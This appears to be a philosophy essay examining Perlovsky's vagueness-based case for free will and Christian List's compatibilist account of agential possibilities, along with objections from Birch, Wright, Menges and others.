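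The philosopher Howard Robinson uses vagueness to argue that people are not brains or bodies. As Zimmerman reconstructs the argument, Robinson holds that brains and bodies are vague, and that vague things exist only as products of the way we conceive the world. People cannot be products of that kind, because somebody has to do the conceiving. Zimmerman is a dualist himself and would welcome the conclusion, but he doubts that vague things depend on minds. He says we need minds to notice a pattern, but the pattern could exist without anyone noticing it.

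If Robinson's argument worked, it would refute premise 1 of the argument from atoms, that people are collections of atoms and molecules. But Perlovsky accepts that premise and rejects dualism. Perkins argues that vagueness is instead a problem for dualists, because strong versions of dualism cannot allow for borderline cases of consciousness.

### Bridge laws for vague words

Perlovsky might accept all this and still say that vagueness rules out reduction, even if molecules determine what people do. Reduction needs bridge laws, which link mental terms to molecular ones. "Prefers tea" has borderline cases, but any set of molecular states that physics can define has sharp boundaries, so no such set seems able to match the preference exactly.

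The guest's tea is a counterexample to the general principle. "Hot" is vague, and nobody can say at exactly which temperature a cooling cup of tea stops being hot. But how hot the tea is depends on its temperature, which physicists can explain by the motion of molecules, so the vagueness of "hot" doesn't put the heat of tea beyond physics.

Each theory of vagueness leaves room for some kind of bridge law:

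| Theory | What a bridge law for "prefers tea" could be |
|---|---|
| Supervaluationism | A different sharp law for each acceptable sharpening of "prefers" |
| Degrees of truth | A rule that gives each molecular state a number, the degree to which someone in that state prefers tea |
| Epistemicism | One sharp law, whose exact boundary nobody could know |

Scientists often give vague words precise definitions. "Obese" is vague, for example, but one common test counts people as obese if their weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters is over 30. This changes the meaning of the word slightly, but Ernest Nagel's account of reduction allows for approximations, so such a change would not invalidate a bridge law.

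We know of no physical quantity like temperature that corresponds to "prefers tea." This is a serious obstacle to reduction, but it would be just as serious if the term were perfectly precise.

In his paper on the spiritually sublime, Perlovsky also argues that high-level concepts cannot be reduced to finite combinations of simpler ones, because a high-level decision is a choice among infinitely many combinations and so involves "infinite information". But earlier in the same paper he says he will use "infinite" for a very large finite number, one greater than the number of interactions between elementary particles in the life of the universe. Elsewhere he gives 100¹⁰⁰ as a number of roughly that size. Picking out one of 100¹⁰⁰ possibilities takes about 665 yes-or-no answers, or 84 bytes, so a choice among that many combinations does not involve infinite information.

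The lack of a bridge law does not undermine any premise of the argument from atoms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains that, under supervenience, a lower level can determine a higher one even if no definition links the two.

### A question for classical logic

Perlovsky's claim about logic is more ambitious, and he changed it between versions. In 2010 he wrote that, because of the properties of representations near the top of the hierarchy, the question of whether free will exists "cannot be formulated within classical logic". In the 2012 version, published in the *Open Journal of Philosophy*, he wrote instead that classical logic cannot answer the question. The earlier claim implies that philosophers who argue about free will are not really arguing about anything, whereas the later one implies that their question is real but that they need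 a different method to answer it.

The 2010 wording is hard to understand. In the sentence just before it, Perlovsky says that the question, understood as a way of settling the debate over determinism, exists in classical logic, though not as a fundamental scientific question. He may mean that philosophers have asked a crisp question that misses the vague idea people actually have. If so, he needs to explain what that idea is and why the question misses it.

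Russell thought that logic applies only to precise languages, which is similar to the 2010 view. Few philosophers now agree, because nearly all words are vague, including many in science, so logic would be of very little use if Russell were right. Yet a doctor who knows that all bald patients burn easily and that her patient is bald can conclude that he burns easily, without first defining "bald".

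H. G. Wells made a subtler complaint in 1908. He wrote that "every tool is a little loose in its handle", and that a long chain of reasoning loses a little truth at each step, even if nobody makes a mistake. The theory of degrees of truth makes this precise, and the paradox about baldness shows that the losses can be serious when there are many steps. But the Consequence Argument uses Rule Beta only twice. If its premises about the past and the laws were each only 0.99 true, and each use of Beta lost no more truth than an ordinary "if … then" step, the conclusion would still be at least 0.98 true.

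Supervaluationism does not help much either. It keeps all the theorems of classical logic but gives up a few rules of inference, such as reductio ad absurdum, which proves a claim by deriving a contradiction from its denial. The steps of the Consequence Argument don't use those rules. Rejecting the argument would still mean rejecting Alpha, Beta or one of the premises, as compatibilists do, usually for reasons other than vagueness.

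The 2012 wording has a better defense. Perhaps ordinary speakers have never settled what "she could have taken coffee" means. It could mean that this was possible with every molecule and every law held fixed, or only that she would have taken coffee if she had preferred it. If determinism is true, the sentence is false on the first reading and may well be true on the second. A supervaluationist who accepted both readings as sharpenings would say it is neither true nor false.

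W. V. O. Quine made a similar point about John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Locke thought each man had moved to the other's body. Quine thought nothing in our past use of "same person" settles the question, because we have never had to deal with a case like it. Similarly, people choosing drinks have never had to say whether they were holding their molecules fixed.

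This is an interesting way to understand the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists, but it does not support Perlovsky's conclusion that science can accept free will. If it is neither true nor false that the guest could have taken coffee, we should shrug, as Quine recommends. The two readings of "could" also differ so much that the word looks ambiguous rather than vague. A speaker can say which meaning of an ambiguous word she intends, and classical logic can then deal with each meaning separately.

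"Free" has borderline cases. A guest with a strong craving for caffeine may be neither clearly free nor clearly unfree to refuse coffee, and we might hesitate over someone who is half asleep or very drunk. But the argument from atoms concludes that even a relaxed, wide-awake guest with no cravings has no free will. If her case is clear, the vagueness of "free" gives us no reason to suspend judgment about it.

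So the claim about logic challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion and the rules that support premise 5 (that in a deterministic world nobody can do anything except what they actually do). It does not directly challenge any of the premises. Vagueness alone does not discredit either the step or the rules.

### Who needs a predictive model?

Perlovsky complains that reductionists have only logic, and no predictive model of decisions. One could read this as a challenge to premise 3, on the grounds that we have no reason to believe molecules fix our decisions if nobody has derived a single decision from molecular laws.

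Most of the evidence for premise 3, however, does not come from derivations. Nobody can calculate from the motions of air molecules whether it will rain in Boston a year from today. We still think the molecules will determine this, together with whatever chance events physics allows, because molecules have followed the same laws wherever anyone has tested them and nothing else seems to be involved in making rain. The evidence about decisions is of the same kind, though weaker because brains are harder to study than clouds. But the lack of a predictive model is not a reason to think molecules behave differently in brains.

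Perlovsky accepts this sort of reasoning in chemistry. He writes that scientists cannot always derive the behavior of complex molecules from their atoms, but do not doubt that they could with enough effort and computing power. He says this reasoning fails at the higher levels of the mind, but his main reason is the argument about infinite information.

He also reports that Einstein liked thermodynamics because physicists had developed it without reducing it to mechanics. So a science can succeed before anyone reduces it. But physicists later derived the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas from mechanics, so the success of a higher-level science does not show that nobody will ever reduce it.

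The demand for a model also applies to Perlovsky. In the 2010 version of his paper, he says that a scientific theory needs "unambiguous predictions that can be experimentally verified", and promises some. The 2012 version omits this requirement for his own theory. In the paper on the spiritually sublime, he admits that brain imaging has confirmed dynamic logic only at the lower levels of perception. He has no tested model of how anyone makes a moral decision, and none in which molecular laws leave a decision open. If the lack of a model counts against the reductionist, it counts against him too, and the fair conclusion would be that we don't know, not that the reductionist is "plainly wrong".

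### Free will as a cultural concept

Near the end of his paper, Perlovsky says that free will does not exist in inanimate matter but does exist "as a cultural concept", made up of what a culture's texts, arts and customs contain about it. Each person learns the concept through language and slowly develops a personal version of it from experience. He thinks this version determines how people think and act and what responsibility they take.

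Following the psychologist Julian Jaynes, Perlovsky says that only the gods have free will in the *Iliad*, while Ulysses shows a good deal of it in the *Odyssey* a hundred years later. This may be true of the poems, but it is unlikely that Greeks gained the ability to make choices during that century. Perlovsky also says that a belief in free will guided people unconsciously for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone thought about it. The poems therefore show a change in the concept people used to describe themselves, not in their capacity to choose.

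Some things exist because people believe in them. A banknote, for example, is money only because people treat it as money. Dotsenko and Pchelina (2021) think free will is similar. In *Free Will as a Paradox*, they regard it as a social construct that people use as a psychological tool, and write that it is "generated by the very act of believing in it".

They tested the effect of the belief on 340 people aged 30 to 50. One group read ten quotations from Sam Harris's *Free Will*, which deny that people have free will. Another read ten from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who believed that people can always decide how to respond to their conditions. A control group filled in a questionnaire about their inner dialogues. Everyone then said what they would do in five situations in which values conflicted. The researchers scored each answer for maturity, from 0 for refusing to decide to 8 for a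 creative solution that served two or more values. The group that read Frankl scored higher than the group that read Harris (p = 0.014), and the control group scored about halfway between them.

The difference may not be due to beliefs about free will. Frankl's quotations praise people who stand up to their circumstances, so they may have encouraged bolder answers whatever readers believed. The participants also only said what they would do, and their scores depended on the researchers' own theory of maturity. In 2022 Oliver Genschow and his colleagues combined the results of 145 experiments of this type and found that reading such passages weakens belief in free will, but they found no evidence that this changes how people behave.

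If the belief does make people choose more maturely, it would be useful and would be one of the causes of what they do. A determinist can accept this. Harris's quotations would also have been a cause of what their readers did, but that would not make determinism true.

The comparison with money fits some parts of free will better than others. Being responsible for an act is partly a status that other people give us, and a society could extend it to more or fewer people, much as it can decide what counts as money. Being able to take the coffee is more like being able to swim. Confidence helps a swimmer, but a shared belief that someone can swim doesn't make them able to.

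People can therefore have the concept of free will even if the conclusion of the argument from atoms is true and nobody has the capacity. The concept of witchcraft has likewise shaped a good deal of conduct, although nobody has magical powers. If Perlovsky thinks that having the concept gives people the capacity, he needs to deny premise 5 by explaining how they can do otherwise in a deterministic world, or deny premise 6 by explaining how they control what chance affects.

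### A vague thought in a physical brain

A reductionist has a simple reply to all four arguments. If monism is true, a vague thought is a state of the brain, and its molecules behave as lawfully as those in any other state. Dotsenko and Pchelina point out that nobody looks for the content of a document in the electrical processes on a computer's circuit boards. Readers have no reason to look there, but those processes still determine every letter on the screen, including the letters of a vague word like "bald". Perlovsky's own equations support the reductionist. In the example of the four rooms, the models started out vague, but a fixed rule took them to a single outcome.

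Perlovsky's best answer would be to accept this and stop treating determinism as the opposite of freedom. He could then explain how vagueness helps a person choose. Suppose the guest begins with a vague wish for something warm, which partly fits both tea and coffee. Her memory of lying awake, her idea of a polite guest and her plans for tomorrow help sharpen the wish until only tea fits it. A creature with only crisp rules, such as "if offered coffee, take it", could not adapt as well to a situation its rules did not cover. On this view, her deciding is the process that turns the vague wish into a crisp one. The molecules' activity does not override her choice, because that process consists of their activity.

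This would be a respectable form of compatibilism, and it would deny premise 5. Perlovsky would give up very little by accepting it, since he mentions the opposition between determinism and freedom only when he summarizes other people's arguments. But vagueness would then help explain how people control their actions, and would no longer be a reason to think that physics does not fix those actions. Other compatibilists could explain control without mentioning vagueness.

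Perlovsky would also have to explain a passage in the paper on the spiritually sublime, where he says that the representation at the top of the hierarchy is mostly unconscious and that the conscious self does not command it. Instead, the representation "owns and commands one's self at its highest levels". If so, it is not obvious that the guest is in control. Perlovsky could reply that she is the whole hierarchy, not just its conscious part, so she is guiding herself when her deepest purposes guide her. This is plausible, though he does not say it.

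Thagard (2018) defends a "multilevel materialism" that combines molecular, neural, mental and social mechanisms, which is close to Perlovsky's monism with a hierarchy, but he accepts a weaker kind of free will than Perlovsky wants. Thagard concludes that science makes the traditional concept of free will implausible, and that people have "freeish" will, which is consistent with decisions resulting from brain processes.

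Perlovsky could also answer that the guest's wish for something warm fits a huge number of molecular states, some of which may lead to tea and others to coffee. If we describe her only by her wish, more than one future seems open. But this answer depends on leaving out detail, not on borderline cases. It would work just as well if we sorted her molecular states into groups with sharp boundaries.

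## Can a person have options that their molecules do not?

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, sorts molecular states into groups with sharp boundaries and argues that people can have several options even if their molecules have only one possible future. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) accepts that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, and thinks that accounts based on conditionals or dispositions make this ability too weak. When the guest takes tea, he wants it to be unconditionally possible for her to take coffee instead. He therefore agrees with incompatibilists about what free will requires, and denies only that determinism rules it out.

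### Two kinds of possibility

List's model has the following parts:

- A physical state is a complete description of the world at one moment, down to the last particle.
- A physical history assigns a physical state to every moment. The laws of physics allow some histories and exclude others.
- An agential state describes people and their everyday surroundings in psychological terms. It includes what the guest wants, believes and intends, and which pots are on the table.
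- A map, written σ, assigns exactly one agential state to each physical state. It can assign the same agential state to many physical states.
- An agential history is the result of applying σ to every moment of a physical history that the laws allow.

In this model, determinism means that if two physical histories agree up to some moment, they agree forever.

An event is *physically possible* at a given moment if it happens in some allowed physical history that matches the actual one up to that moment. An action is *agentially possible* for a person at a given moment if she does it in some agential history that matches her actual one up to that moment. Both definitions hold the past fixed, but the physical past contains far more detail than the agential past.

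Suppose there are only four physical states. State s1 leads only to t1, in which the guest takes tea, and s2 leads only to t2, in which she takes coffee. In both s1 and s2 she likes both drinks, sees both pots and has not decided. The two states differ only in the positions of a few ions, which a psychological description would leave out, so σ assigns both the agential state "undecided".

| Physical history | Agential history |
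|---|---|
| s1, then t1 | Undecided, then takes tea |
| s2, then t2 | Undecided, then takes coffee |

The physical histories never branch, but the agential histories start the same way and then diverge. If the guest is in s1, taking coffee is physically impossible for her, because s1 leads only to t1. It is still agentially possible, because one agential history that begins as hers did ends with coffee.

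The mathematics is sound, and Butterfield reached the same result independently. But the result depends on the map. If s2 also led to tea, "undecided" would still have two realizations, but the guest would not have the option of coffee. So multiple realizability is not enough. The realizations must also lead to different actions, and their histories must match in every agential respect up to the moment in question. List shows that determinism allows such realizations, but not that real brains have them. They probably do, since small differences among nerve cells can grow, but nobody has shown this for a particular decision.

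Which options the guest has also depends on how finely we describe her. Suppose psychologists discovered that people in s1 have a faint aversion to bitter smells. Then s1 and s2 would be different agential states, and coffee would no longer be agentially possible for her. List accepts this consequence, and says that a deterministic psychology would refute his view. He thinks we are unlikely to get one, because genes, upbringing and education explain only part of the variation in how people behave. Still, it is a little odd that people would have fewer options as psychology improved. List would have to say that the better theory had corrected a mistake about which options they had.

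### Options in the human sciences

List's other argument is meant to show that agential possibilities are real and not just a way of talking. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, gives it two premises:

1. Our best explanations of human behavior describe people as agents who have goals, choose between alternatives and control what they do. We cannot do without this description, and it is compatible with the rest of science.
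2. If our best explanations cannot do without something, and it is compatible with the rest of science, we are at least provisionally justified in believing that it is real.

List gives the example of one taxi driver who takes him to Victoria Station on Monday and another who takes him to King's Cross on Tuesday. A physicist would struggle to say what the two trips have in common, but they are easy to explain if both drivers understood where he wanted to go and decided to take him there. List also points out that unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics, yet nobody concludes from this that unemployment does not exist.

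Premise 1 contains the three conditions that List considers necessary and jointly sufficient for free will. A person must act toward goals on the basis of beliefs and desires (intentional agency), have alternative possibilities to choose from, and have causal control over their actions. List explains causal control in terms of difference-making, as he and Menzies did in their reply to Kim.

When we explain what people do, we usually refer to what else they could have done. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, observes that we ask why someone voted for one party and not another, or why they kept an appointment when they could have missed it. Options that nobody takes can also affect what people do. For example, a polite guest may take the medium slice of cake if there is a larger one on the plate, but the small slice if the medium one is the largest.

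A critic could say that these explanations need only options that people *believe* they have. List replies that decision theorists already distinguish the options available to someone from the smaller set she considers, so they can't mean only imagined ones. This is a good reply, but he doesn't rule out another reading so easily. When an economist lists tea and coffee as the guest's options, it may be enough that the guest would get whichever she chose and that her reasons affect her choice. Both can be true even if her psychology is as deterministic as her molecules. So the human sciences seem to need options, but it is less clear that they need List's kind.

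*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) applies the same three conditions to machines. A chess computer compares possible moves and picks the best, but List does not think it has free will, because we can explain its play equally well as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. On his view, an AI system would have free will if treating it as an agent that chooses gave a clearly better explanation of what it does. The system could run on deterministic algorithms and would not need to be conscious. List treats a successful explanation as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in. Even so, he suggests that a system might qualify because it is too complex for any other explanation to be practical, and it would be strange if the guest's freedom depended on how much physicists can calculate.

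### The everyday meaning of "can"

Linguistics also offers some support for List's view. Angelika Kratzer argued in the 1970s that "can" always means "can, in view of" something, which speakers often leave unsaid. A Londoner can get to Paris by plane, train or overnight bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of her bank balance. Kratzer imagines a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a philosopher who answers that the murderer couldn't have, given the whole situation of the crime, including all his dispositions. The philosopher has misunderstood the judge, who was asking about only some aspects of the situation. List thinks that we normally ask what people can do in view of their capacities as agents, not the position of every particle.

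This is probably right about judges. Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, doubts that it is right about everyone else. He imagines that Afia, who has won the Nobel Prize in physics, once thought about becoming a lawyer. When someone asks whether she could have become one, they might mean any of three things:

- Did she have the talents a lawyer needs?
- Was a legal career consistent with her psychological state at the time?
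- Was there any course of events, physical and psychological, that she could actually have followed to a legal career?

Menges finds the first reading the most natural. The second is List's, and Menges sees no reason to think it is closer to everyday thought than the third. If determinism is true, the answer on the third reading is no.

### Is it only ignorance?

By Jerry Coyne's test, which puts every molecule back where it was, the guest was in s1 and could only take tea. Calling her "undecided" would then be like saying that a face-down card could be any of the 52, which is true only in the sense that nobody has looked. *No Easy Compatibilism* similarly objects that if we cannot predict her choice from her psychological state, that is a limit on our knowledge and does not give her a real alternative.

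List answers that higher-level indeterminism does not depend on what anyone knows. Even someone who knew that the guest was in s1 could truly say that her psychological state does not determine which drink she takes. He says the critics are only repeating that the *physical* level is deterministic, which he has already granted. He adds that there may be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels could alternate between deterministic and indeterministic, in which case it would make no sense to call the world simply one or the other.

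The last point does not help the guest much. If her choice supervenes on even one deterministic level, that level fixes what she does, whatever is beneath it. List is right that the openness is not just ignorance, but something similar is true of the card. It is a fact about face-down cards in general that they could be any of the 52, but this one is the queen of hearts. Likewise, it may be a fact about undecided people in general that they can take either drink, but the critics doubt that this gives an option to a particular guest in s1.

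Gebharter turns this doubt into a probabilistic model in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* (2020). Applied to the guest, his numerical example has three possible molecular histories, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the first, she has already decided on tea. In the other two she is undecided, and she takes tea in the second and coffee in the third. The probability that an undecided guest takes tea is therefore 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the probability that she takes coffee is 0.625. Since neither probability is zero, she seems to have two options.

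Gebharter then asks what the probabilities represent. If they represent what she knows about her molecules, they can explain why she *feels* free, but they can't show whether she is. If they represent the world itself, the molecules are in one particular state, and the history that follows from it should have a probability of 1. The other two histories then have a probability of 0, so she has only one option.

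List can reject this last step. Determinism implies that each starting state has only one future, but it allows more than one possible starting state. Giving the actual history a probability of 1 holds every molecule fixed, and List denies that we do this when we ask what a person can do. This assignment also removes multiple realizability from the model, because "undecided" then has only one realization with a probability above zero. Gebharter thinks his argument works without multiple realizability, but List's view depends on it.

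### A consequence argument across levels

To answer List's charge that the Consequence Argument mixes levels, Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, builds a version of it inside List's own model. Birch pairs each physical history with an agential history and calls the pair a world. He proposes that a world is open to a person only if both halves are open. The agential half must be a course of action available to her, and the physical half must match the actual physical history so far. "Np" now means that p is true in every world open to her. The argument then goes as follows:

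1. The first state of the universe, the laws of physics and the map σ together entail that the guest takes tea.
2. N(the universe began in that state).
3. N(those are the laws).
4. N(σ is the map from physical to agential states).
5. Therefore, by one use of Rule Alpha and three of Rule Beta, N(the guest takes tea).

Birch points out that List can hardly object to sentences that mix the agential and physical levels, since his own claim that agential states supervene on physical ones mixes them too.

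The argument is valid, so the dispute is about Birch's proposal for which worlds are open. In the four-state example, the proposal excludes coffee because s2 does not match the guest's physical past. Birch complains that List presupposes compatibilism when he defines agential possibility without the physical past. The complaint is fair, but Birch's proposal puts the physical past back in, and he grants that a compatibilist may reject it. He expects many compatibilists to be reluctant to do so, because they agree that people cannot do what is physically impossible. List can accept part of this, since every agential history in his model comes from a physical history that the laws allow, so nobody has the option of running faster than light. The guest still has the option of coffee in his model, because one of those histories includes taking it.

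This also helps with the main objection in *No Easy Compatibilism*, which is that List, like other compatibilists, cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed, but doesn't admit it. On his definitions, it is the past that he does not hold fixed. If the guest had taken coffee, she would have been in s2, and if determinism is true, some molecules would have been in slightly different places at every earlier time, though everything a psychologist or biographer would mention could have been the same. List's reason for letting the molecular past vary is that it plays no part in the human sciences or in ordinary talk about options, although the article says he offers no reason. But the article is right that his view is less of an escape from the old dispute than it first appears.

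The article also compares the guest to someone playing a video game. The player thinks she can bring about either of two outcomes, but the code that happens to be running allows only one. If she found this out, she would conclude that she never had a choice. The comparison is unfair to List in one respect, because the guest is not separate from her molecules in the way the player is separate from the code. The code could give the player an outcome she did not choose.

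### The atom and the slit

In *Compatibilist Libertarianism* (List's own name for his view), Wright (2022) accepts that the model is consistent but argues that it does not fit what we ordinarily believe about our bodies. Suppose you are in London on Friday night, wondering whether to visit a friend in Manchester the next day. Nothing stands in your way, but you stay in London to work. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body could not have been anywhere but London on Saturday. You cannot go to Manchester without your body, so it seems that you could not have gone.

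List would object to the step from what the atoms could do to what the body could do, because "could" means something different in each case. Wright defends the step with another example. A deterministic machine fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light if it hits the surrounding surface. From the outside, every firing looks the same, so in List's model either light could follow. Scientists then add a detector that measures each atom's velocity after its release. After enough trials, they can tell from the reading which light will come on. Once they know that an atom will pass through the slit, it seems wrong to say that the green light could still come on. Wright sees no difference in principle between this machine and a person.

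List has a reply to part of this. When the reading appears on a screen, it becomes a large-scale fact about the machine and distinguishes firings that used to look the same. List can therefore agree that the green light is no longer possible.

This reply leads to a new problem. Suppose a brain scanner in the next room prints a page whenever the guest is in s1, and nobody reads it. If the page is part of her everyday surroundings, then s1 and s2 are now different agential states, and she has lost the option of coffee because of a page she will never see. List could say that no theory of human behavior would include an unread page in the description of her situation. That seems reasonable, but then the page could show that she will take tea even though coffee is supposedly still possible for her.

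### Options and blame

Wright's other objection is that the theories List relies on explain behavior without trying to justify blame, and blame is part of why people care about free will. An anthropologist can explain an ancient religious ritual by describing what the worshippers believed about their gods, without showing that the gods exist or that the ritual was justified. Similarly, economists could be right that people choose between options, and it could still be unfair to blame anyone whose molecules had only one future. In correspondence with Wright, List replied that responsibility belongs to the agential level, so we should look for its conditions there. Wright answers that this does not settle whether one of those conditions is incompatible with determinism.

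Menges illustrates the objection with two murderers. Charlie wants to win the Nobel Prize before Afia does. He thinks about killing her, has doubts, and then does it. His state of mind beforehand had two possible realizations, one of which would have led him to spare her, so by List's definition he could have done otherwise. Dadi has the same desires, doubts and intentions, and also kills Afia, but each of his mental states has only one possible realization, so by List's definition he could not have done otherwise. If this is the ability that matters for responsibility, we should blame Charlie but not Dadi. Yet a second realization would have been an arrangement of molecules that was not in Dadi's head, so it is hard to see why lacking one should excuse him.

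List could answer that Dadi is psychologically determined, and that we already blame people less when their psychology leaves them no choice. But people with compulsions usually deserve less blame because their reasons and doubts have little effect on what they do, whereas Dadi's reasons and doubts have the same effect as Charlie's. This seems to be the most serious objection to List, because it would show that his extra possibility makes no moral difference even if his whole model is correct.

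Menges thinks List starts at the wrong level, not that levels are useless for understanding free will. He thinks we should first ask moral questions: whether we are interested in punishment or only resentment, what would make that response fair or deserved, and how much control a person would need for that. We can then ask psychologists whether people have that much control. Free will might turn out to require the kind of alternatives List describes, or only the ability to respond to reasons.

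### Reasons and luck

In List's model, the guest's psychological state does not determine which drink she takes, which again raises the worry about chance that libertarians face. List replies that having options is different from acting at random, because a person can endorse only one of the actions possible for her. When Martin Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Catholic Church, he is supposed to have said that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have withdrawn it, but that only refusing fitted his convictions.

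If the guest has better reasons to take tea, she takes it for those reasons, and coffee is still possible. List accepts that people often could not have both acted otherwise and endorsed doing so. The guest's option to take coffee is then an option to act against her own judgment, which is not obviously worth having. If her reasons are evenly balanced, the difference between s1 and s2 determines which drink she takes, and she has no control over that difference.

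This fits a little awkwardly with List's condition of causal control. In the difference-making account, moving one ion would not have changed what the guest did, but in the four-state example, a few ions make the difference between tea and coffee. Both can be true if they apply at different times. Before the guest forms an intention, small molecular differences can affect which one she forms. Once she intends to take tea, she will take it however her molecules realize the intention. But then she has alternatives before she forms the intention and control afterward, and the model does not explain how she controls which intention she forms.

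### Sharp groups and vague thoughts

List and Perlovsky both say that people look for free will at the wrong level, but List's argument depends on sharp boundaries between groups of molecular states. Each physical state belongs to exactly one agential state, so we can calculate which actions are agentially possible. Vague boundaries would only make the answer less clear. If s2 were a borderline case of being undecided, there would be no clear answer to whether the guest could have taken coffee.

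List's kind of openness also appears in Perlovsky's equations. In the example of the four rooms, the starting values determined which model came to represent furnished rooms. If we leave out those values and say only that both models started vague, either model could end up representing furnished rooms, although a fixed rule determines which one does. The openness comes from leaving out the values, not from the models' vagueness.

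List also explains his reply much more clearly than Perlovsky does. He denies premise 5 of the argument from atoms, that nobody in a deterministic world can do anything except what they actually do. He argues against it using classical logic and says which discoveries would prove him wrong. Perlovsky infers from the vagueness of high-level representations that the reductionist must be mistaken, but never shows that anyone has more than one option.

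Neither of them explains why the level they choose matters for control. The guest in s1 weighs her reasons, forms an intention and gets the drink she decides on. She would do all this in the same way if s2 did not exist, or if her idea of free will were perfectly precise. List could say that this is enough for free will and stop requiring a second possibility. Dadi would then be as free as Charlie, but List would be defending the kind of compatibilism he set out to improve on.
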